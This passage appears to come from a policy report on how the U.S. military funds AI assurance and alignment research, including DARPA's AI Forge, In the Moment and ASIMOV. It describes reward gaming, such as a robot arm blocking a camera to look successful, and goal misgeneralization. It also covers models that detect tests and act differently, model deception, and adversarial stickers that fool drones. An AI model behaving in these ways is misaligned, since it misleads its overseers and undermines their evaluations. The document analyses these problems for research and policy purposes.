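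CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared this survey with another and found that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects, but their views depended on how the military would use the results. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported on a survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey asked about work on lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance and logistics. Most opposed work on the weapons, while far fewer objected to work on logistics.

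Assurance doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A monitor that stops a taxiing aircraft seems harmless to most people, but the same method could make a targeting system more reliable. Some researchers would welcome that use because it might save civilians, while others would reject it as work on a weapon.

Researchers may also not know, or not want to know, how the military will use their work. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) argues that the label "basic research" draws academics into a military agenda while making it easier for them to avoid thinking of their work as serving lethal ends. This criticism is fair when a call for proposals names a battlefield use, but weaker for a program such as GARD, whose tools anyone can use to protect a civilian system.

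All these surveys predate the war in Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so they are poor evidence of what researchers would accept now. The dispute may have made some researchers more wary of the Pentagon, but cuts to civilian science may have left others with no other source of funding.

### How much defense research is secret?

In fiscal year 2025, classified programs received $35.3 billion of the Pentagon's $143.3 billion for research and testing, or about a quarter, according to the Department of War. The department plans to spend $37.2 billion on them in 2026 and has requested $58.7 billion for 2027. That request is two thirds higher than the 2025 amount but only 17 percent of the total request for research and testing, because the department wants to increase unclassified spending even faster.

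The Army's budget shows where secrecy begins. The figures below are for fiscal year 2025, in millions of dollars.

| Army budget category | Total | In classified lines | Classified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 491 | none | 0% |
| Applied research | 1,121 | 36 | 3% |
| Advanced technology development | 1,692 | 156 | 9% |
| Advanced components and prototypes | 2,340 | 281 | 12% |

The classified share of funding rises as the work gets closer to a usable weapon. The Army is relatively open, however, with only 4 percent of its research and testing money in classified budget lines.

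The public budget doesn't show how much AI assurance work is secret. The classified lines are listed without a subject, and much of the money may be for aircraft and satellites. Open lines can also pay for secret projects, since DARPA's public call invites proposals for classified work. If the Pentagon spent $100 million a year on AI assurance through open lines, and just 1 percent of the classified money also went to assurance, the classified lines would provide $353 million, more than three times as much. It is also possible that none of the classified money goes to assurance.

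### The White House's unpublished framework

Some of DARPA's assurance work has been more open than the government's recent dealings with AI companies, even though secrecy is a common complaint about military research. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that required agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be for the order to cover it. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for companies to let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

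The White House said in early August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the measuring process but not the framework. An official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, called the plans "secret safety measures" and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

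Officials briefed a small group of companies the next day and told them that the framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had mostly been left out and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

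Anyone can read that Boeing's experimental taxiing network left the runway in 9 percent of simulated runs, see how the researchers tested it, and dispute their methods. But outsiders don't know what a company promises under the White House framework, what happens if its model does badly, or how hard the test was if it passes. Companies outside the group have to decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen.

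The order is about models that could help someone attack computer systems, not about whether models work reliably, so the framework would be incomplete as a form of assurance even if it were published.

### Should researchers publish weaknesses?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for a specific weakness in equipment that is already in use. If a report describes a sticker that sends a drone off the runway, an enemy who reads it can print the sticker and use it. Software companies can often fix a flaw within days, but engineers may have to retrain and retest a neural network, and the new version may be no better. An attack that works on one network also often works on another, so even results from a public network can help someone attack a secret one.

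It also makes sense to hide some test questions, because a company that knew exactly what the government would ask could train its model to do well on those questions without making it safer. TrojAI's testers kept some of their models hidden to prevent this, and later released large datasets to the public.

Critics reply that evidence outsiders cannot examine gives them little reason for confidence. A column in Semafor compared the White House framework to approving drugs or testing car safety by secret methods. It also suggested that the government may have little to hide yet, because testing of advanced models is so immature. If so, publishing the methods would reveal little and might attract people who could improve them.

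Assurance research also supports this reply. Tramèr, Carlini and their colleagues were able to break 13 defenses in 2020 because the designers had published them. If the defenses had been secret, their owners might have kept trusting them until an enemy found the flaws. Reviewers with clearances can find mistakes too, but there are fewer of them, and many depend on the Pentagon for their next contract.

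Cryptographers have mostly settled the same argument in favor of openness. NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard in a public competition in which experts from around the world tried to break each other's designs, and the National Security Agency later approved the winner to protect top secret information. But a cipher's security depends on a key that its users can keep secret and change, whereas a neural network has no such key, and an attacker who learns everything about it can usually fool it. Cryptography is therefore a strong argument for publishing test methods and defenses, but a weaker one for publishing all the details of a military network.

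A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the test design and the results on public systems, and to withhold an attack that works on a particular drone until engineers have fixed the fault. The Pentagon could also give some outside reviewers security clearances and let them publish a general judgment. But somebody has to release the remaining details later, when that won't benefit the agency and might embarrass it. DOT&E took its public reports off its website, so even published evidence can become harder to find after a change of leadership.

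## Do military priorities leave room for alignment research?

DARPA has recently asked for proposals on several central problems in alignment, including AI systems that learn the wrong goal and systems that behave differently when they detect a test. But DARPA counts a system as successful if it does what its operator intends. The agency mostly leaves other funders to study whether the operator's aims are right and how the system affects everyone else.

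### How a mission shapes research

Defense agencies narrow the range of research questions before they receive any proposals. Officials identify something the armed forces need, a program manager turns it into a technical problem, and the agency states in its call for proposals how it will measure success. If the need is to taxi aircraft with fewer ground staff, DARPA might pay for better monitors and judge them by how many warnings they miss. A team could do honest and excellent work on those monitors without asking whether airfields should depend on them. The team would be free to ask, but its funding wouldn't cover the research needed to answer.

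Historians have argued for decades about how this kind of selection affected American physics after the Second World War. In 1949, according to Daniel Kevles's *The Physicists*, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96 percent of federal money for university research in the physical sciences. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that physicists only believed they were choosing their own subjects, because the military was generous and seldom interfered. He thought their discipline had gradually turned from understanding nature toward techniques and devices that the military could use.

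Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman was comparing postwar physics with a pure version that had never existed. He argued that physics has no natural course from which money can divert it, and that physicists had helped decide what the government wanted from them.

The maser, a forerunner of the laser, can support either historian's argument. Charles Townes thought of it in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves, and the armed services paid for his laboratory at Columbia. It was the sort of device Forman had in mind, but astronomers later used masers to pick up faint signals from space, including the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

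Forman and Kevles disagreed more about what physicists would have done with money from other sources than about who had paid for what. Nobody can observe that alternative, but the comparison is a little easier for AI because companies, charities and civilian agencies also fund alignment research. If those funders support work on a question and the Pentagon never does, military priorities are a likely reason.

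*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) shows the Pentagon's priorities before it had much interest in large language models. The study found 789 pieces of research related to autonomy and 287 related to AI, with some overlap, in the fiscal year 2020 research budgets of the armed services and DARPA. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the 789 descriptions (about 2 percent) and 11 of the 287 (about 4 percent). More than two thirds of the money for AI research was also for autonomy, and much of that was for unmanned vehicles.

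The 2 and 4 percent come from a count of "trust," not of all safety research. The researchers counted it because they wanted to know whether anyone was studying how soldiers come to rely on machines too little or too much. They decided not to count safety projects, since any list of search terms would miss relevant work or bring in irrelevant work. Instead they read the project descriptions and judged that most did not mention safety or security. DARPA led the exceptions, with programs such as GARD and Assured Autonomy. Budget descriptions are short, so some of the other projects may have dealt with safety without mentioning it.

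### The start of AI Forge

In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for DARPA to lead a research program on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within set limits and responsive to people), and adversarial robustness. DARPA would collaborate with NSF and CAISI, the testing center at NIST. FAS had earlier urged officials to make AI assurance and security a research priority in the plan.

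AI Forge grew out of a workshop that the agencies held in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the June 1 announcement that launched the program, lists 15 research challenges, to be revisited every six months. Marge (2026), the program's manager, argues in *Frontier AI for National Security* that public money is needed because companies optimize AI for speed and usefulness, while the military needs systems it can trust under attack, and the market will not close that gap on its own.

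DARPA leads the council that governs the program, and NSF is co-lead. CAISI (now CAISSI) helped write the challenges. The AI companies advise on the research and are to provide access to their models. In return, DARPA offers them credibility with national security customers and a chance to shape how the government verifies AI. The arrangement gives the companies some influence over which faults researchers look for in products the companies will sell. It also gives professors access to models few universities could afford to build.

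DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities, described several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each for a project lasting up to a year. Nearly 130 universities responded. The nonprofit Riverside Research runs the forum through which they apply.

The first round was smaller than the request had suggested. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed a budget cap of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing. Each university could submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge. In late August 2026 the forum had 129 member institutions and no active projects, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed the first round as closed to applicants. By late November GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a second set of challenges but no winners from the first. It still gave October 23 as the due date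 for a new schedule, a month after that date had passed.

| Area | Challenges in the first round | Challenges in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | none | 2 |

The new assurance area covers two problems. The first, checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, was already in the original list under interpretability. The second, keeping the evidence for a system's safety up to date as conditions change, resembles what Assured Autonomy tried to do for taxiing aircraft.

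AI Forge is a sign of what DARPA will pay for, but it is small. Ten awards at the first round's cap would cost $15 million, about a third of 1 percent of DARPA's regular budget for 2026. The program is also too new to be evidence of political resilience. A later administration might drop a program that began in a Trump White House plan, although DARPA funded work on explaining and hardening AI well before that plan. The program has a civilian sponsor in NSF, but the White House wants to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

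### Alignment problems that DARPA will fund

Parts of *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants to the program, read like an agenda for alignment research. The guide describes many AI failures as "failures of intent" and names two causes.

One alignment problem is goal misspecification, in which trainers reward something other than what they want. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a robot arm being trained to grasp objects. People watched it through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to succeed. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping.

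The other is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn it. CNAS describes a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. A network trained to steer an aircraft along a runway's painted centerline could have a similar fault if it had learned to follow a row of lights instead. It would pass every test on runways where the two were parallel.

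CNAS treats misalignment as a separate problem from ordinary unreliability because an unreliable system usually improves as it becomes more capable, while a system that has learned the wrong goal may just get better at pursuing it.

In its guide, AI Forge also asks for research on deception and on how AI agents can pass tests by recognizing them as tests. The second problem has been getting worse. CNAS reports that on some of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time in 2025, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor.

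In general terms, the control challenges are to find ways to state goals accurately, keep systems within limits, and let people notice and correct mistakes, including in systems more capable than today's. One aim is a model that can detect when it is unsure and ask for help if the stakes are high. The challenge on scientific work concerns how people can check an AI system's work when the system is better at the task than they are, a problem that alignment researchers call scalable oversight and that has no special connection to war.

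A professor who studies any of these subjects could therefore apply without disguising the work as something else. But each university may submit only one abstract, so an alignment researcher has to win an internal competition before DARPA sees the idea. AI companies and nonprofits do much of the research on alignment, but only universities and military academies can lead a project, and outside partners need approval. A year is also short for theoretical work, as computer scientists found when DARPA moved to short milestones in the early 2000s.

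### Whose intent?

The guide's definition of success is narrower than its list of problems. It calls for evidence of a model's "adherence to operator intent" and says misalignment occurs when an agent's learned goals "diverge from operator intent". CNAS also uses "alignment" in this sense, but notes that others include whether an AI system's effects on society are good. The Pentagon's AI office has defined alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values", which is closer to the wider sense but does not specify which humans.

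The difference matters when the operator is wrong. For example, an intelligence analyst might ask a model to search records about Americans that the agency has no legal right to hold. A model aligned only with the analyst would run the search, while one with wider aims might refuse or alert the agency's lawyers. CNAS lists illegal intelligence collection among the severe consequences of unreliable AI, but it also lists "inappropriate whistleblowing" as a possible form of misalignment. Together, these suggest that a model should respect the law but not try to enforce it on its own. AI Forge's guide does not discuss what a model should do when an operator's intent conflicts with the law.

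Three kinds of question fall outside the guide:

- Whose values should count when an operator, a commander, Congress and an ally want different things?
- Should the military build a particular system at all?
- How much harm might the system do to people who never use it?

The guide partly addresses the last omission. It mentions privacy and calls for protection against harmful actions by AI systems that carry out scientific experiments. But none of the 15 challenges counts harm to civilians when measuring success. Program staff would want to know why a targeting aid mistook a farmer for a soldier, because the error defeats the operator's intent, but if the operator knowingly accepts too much risk to farmers, the system has worked as intended.

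Supporters of the narrow definition reasonably reply that a system nobody can steer cannot serve good aims either, so control by the operator is a necessary first step. The military also has a fuller answer than most companies to the question of whose values count, because soldiers must follow the laws of war, rules of engagement and orders from a chain of command that leads to elected officials. An engineer who built private moral views into a weapon would bypass these constraints. On this view, researchers should make AI obedient and leave decisions about its use to people whom voters can replace.

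That division of labor works only if others in the system check that commanders keep to the law, that testers can report bad news, and that the public learns enough to object. The staff cuts at DOT&E and the disappearance of its public reports make it harder for those working only on obedience to assume these checks are happening.

### Research that speeds adoption

The agencies also want AI Forge to help industry and government adopt AI faster. DARPA presents this as a hypothesis, and NSF calls it the principle behind the program's design. The aim can be compatible with safety, because sound evidence lets a commander use a good system and reject a bad one. But a safer system can still cause more accidents if people use it more. Suppose research cuts a model's rate of dangerous errors from one in 1,000 uses to one in 2,000. If commanders then use the model five times as often because it is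 safer, the total number of errors rises to two and a half times what it was. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the model replaces, since tired people also make dangerous errors.

The guide supports continual learning, a disputed technology in which a system keeps changing as it receives new data in the field. Engineers can instead retrain a model at intervals, but the guide says this is often too slow in combat. It acknowledges that an enemy could gradually corrupt the system by feeding it misleading data, but it maintains that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks".

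This is a large judgment to make before the research is done. Periodic retraining already makes old test results hard to reuse, and a system that learns continually may change within hours of being tested. A team could still seek funding to make continual learning more secure, and if every team failed, that would be a reason not to use it. But a team that proposed to study whether frequent retraining and retesting is good enough would be arguing against its sponsor's stated view. None of the nine titles in the second round mentions continual learning, so DARPA may have changed its mind or moved the subject under a broader heading.

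The Pentagon's leaders have made a similar judgment about AI as a whole. In the department's January 2026 AI strategy, they accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS, which quotes the line, calls the strategy's urgency appropriate but thinks alignment will matter more as systems improve. It argues that agencies currently limit what AI systems may see and do, but that as the systems become more capable, an agency will gain more by lifting those limits and lose more if a system's goals are wrong.

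### Measuring agreement when good people disagree

Operator intent is hard to define even when everyone means well. Two experienced medics with too few supplies may treat different patients first, and neither is clearly wrong. Ordinary AI testing compares a system's answers with the correct ones, so it doesn't work when there is no agreed correct answer.

DARPA announced In the Moment in March 2022 to deal with this problem, choosing medical triage as its main test and planning about three and a half years of work. The program's approach came from medical imaging, where specialists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ and researchers have to evaluate software anyway. It has four steps:

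1. Researchers give trusted medics difficult scenarios and record their choices.
2. They use the choices to estimate each medic's priorities, such as how strictly the medic follows protocol or how much risk the medic will take.
3. They give the same scenarios to an algorithm and compare its priorities with those of the medics.
4. They ask experienced people whether they would hand decisions to the algorithm.

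Suppose researchers rate willingness to take risks from 0 to 1. One medic scores 0.2, another scores 0.8, and an algorithm scores 0.7. The algorithm differs from the first medic by 0.5 and from the second by only 0.1. These numbers don't determine which medic the algorithm should resemble. An official has to make that value judgment, which the method makes explicit.

Brian Hu and colleagues reported early results from the program in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). Using 62 triage scenarios, they told several openly available language models which of six priorities to follow and checked whether the models picked the matching option. The priorities included fairness, risk aversion, and moral desert, the idea that some patients deserve help more than others. Simple written instructions could shift the models' choices in the intended direction, though the effect depended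 on the model and the priority.

Hu and colleagues improved the results by asking a model the same question several times under the desired instruction and several times under its opposite, then subtracting the second set of votes from the first. For example, a model told to be fair might choose patient A three times and patient B twice. Told to be unfair, it might choose A four times and B once. Subtracting gives −1 for A and +1 for B, so the system chooses B. The subtraction removes the model's general preference for A, which has nothing to do with fairness.

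The experiment shows that a model can follow a stated priority in a multiple-choice exercise, but not that the priority is good or that the model would apply it sensibly to a real casualty whose condition was unclear. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and later ones may follow such instructions more accurately. The method could be useful outside the military, since hospitals face the same disagreements. But patients do not supply the reference answers, so an algorithm could closely match a group of trusted medics and still repeat a bias they all shared.

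A second DARPA program, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), dealt with the ethics of autonomous weapons. It began under Biden in 2024. DARPA wanted benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. Companies including Lockheed Martin and RTX won contracts to develop the benchmarks, as did the University of New South Wales in Australia.

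One contractor, COVAR, planned to represent a scenario and the commander's intent as a network of facts, and use it to rate how hard the ethical problem was. A drone that finds a lone tank in a desert would have an easy case. The rating would rise if the tank were beside a clinic, the camera image were poor, or the commander's orders did not mention civilians. Testers could then increase the difficulty step by step and look for the point where the drone began to make bad decisions. They would learn more from this than from a statement that the drone's maker follows ethical principles.

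When ASIMOV began, its public record consisted of plans like this one, not scores, so it is weaker evidence than In the Moment that the approach works. The program judges systems by the "military operational values" in its full name, which are based on the law and the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. A system could do well on every benchmark and still be unacceptable to someone who thinks that no machine should decide to kill. DARPA's advisers on the ethical, legal and social implications of such programs can raise that objection, but DARPA did not create ASIMOV to research whether autonomous weapons should exist.

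### Does the work transfer to civilian AI?

The optimistic view is that military and civilian AI systems can have the same technical faults. An agent trained to "get the coin" might instead learn to "go right", whether it works for an army or an airline. CNAS notes that many tools for finding misalignment also help find sabotage, so military security funding can serve both purposes. It also argues that AI companies are likely to invest too little in alignment because they compete for customers, and it wants DARPA, IARPA and NSF to fill the gap. A LessWrong post sharing Marge's letter to universities, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, called AI Forge a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. The military would then benefit from alignment research as well as fund it, which could protect soldiers and civilians if the methods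 work.

AI Forge's rules support this view. Its projects count as fundamental research, and the teams are supposed to release their results under permissive open-source licenses. GARD's test tools are a precedent for such releases. NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said the program would benefit national security and "ultimately, all Americans".

Critics argue that military money changes what people mean by safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contends that officials who frame AI as a race for national security accept lower safety standards to adopt it faster. It adds that this could weaken the United States against China, because an enemy could exploit flaws in hastily adopted systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons that use AI to choose targets or make battlefield decisions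 threaten both military effectiveness and the openness of AI research. It proposes regulation based on how the models behave in practice, so it objects to these uses and the lack of rules more than to technical work on reliability.

Making a model better for military use also does not always make it safer for civilian use. CNAS points out that AI companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the armed forces sometimes need a model to withhold information, deceive an enemy or help use force. Training a model to do these things only when authorized is harder than training it never to do them. If the training is imperfect, a model that learned to deceive for military operations could also deceive in other work. A method that makes a model follow its operator more faithfully also makes it more useful to an operator with bad aims.

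The government can influence civilian models through what it buys as well as what it funds. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. CNAS warns that if agencies penalized companies whenever this happened, the companies might train their models to stop revealing the intention, which could hide the problem without fixing it. Because companies often sell related models to the military and the public, civilians could end up using models that are harder to check.

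On the evidence so far, the methods of military-funded research transfer to civilian use more easily than its priorities do. A test for goal misgeneralization works the same way whoever pays for it, and the triage experiments could help a hospital. But a hospital or city that adopts the methods still has to decide whose intent the system should follow and who should be able to object, and DARPA's programs offer little help with that. The programs may also attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on such questions, although some might have had no funding.

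AI Forge should eventually provide better evidence. No project was active in late August 2026, and each will run for 12 months, so the first teams are unlikely to finish before late summer 2027. If they publish their code as planned, a civilian laboratory could run the same tests on its own models and see whether they detect anything.
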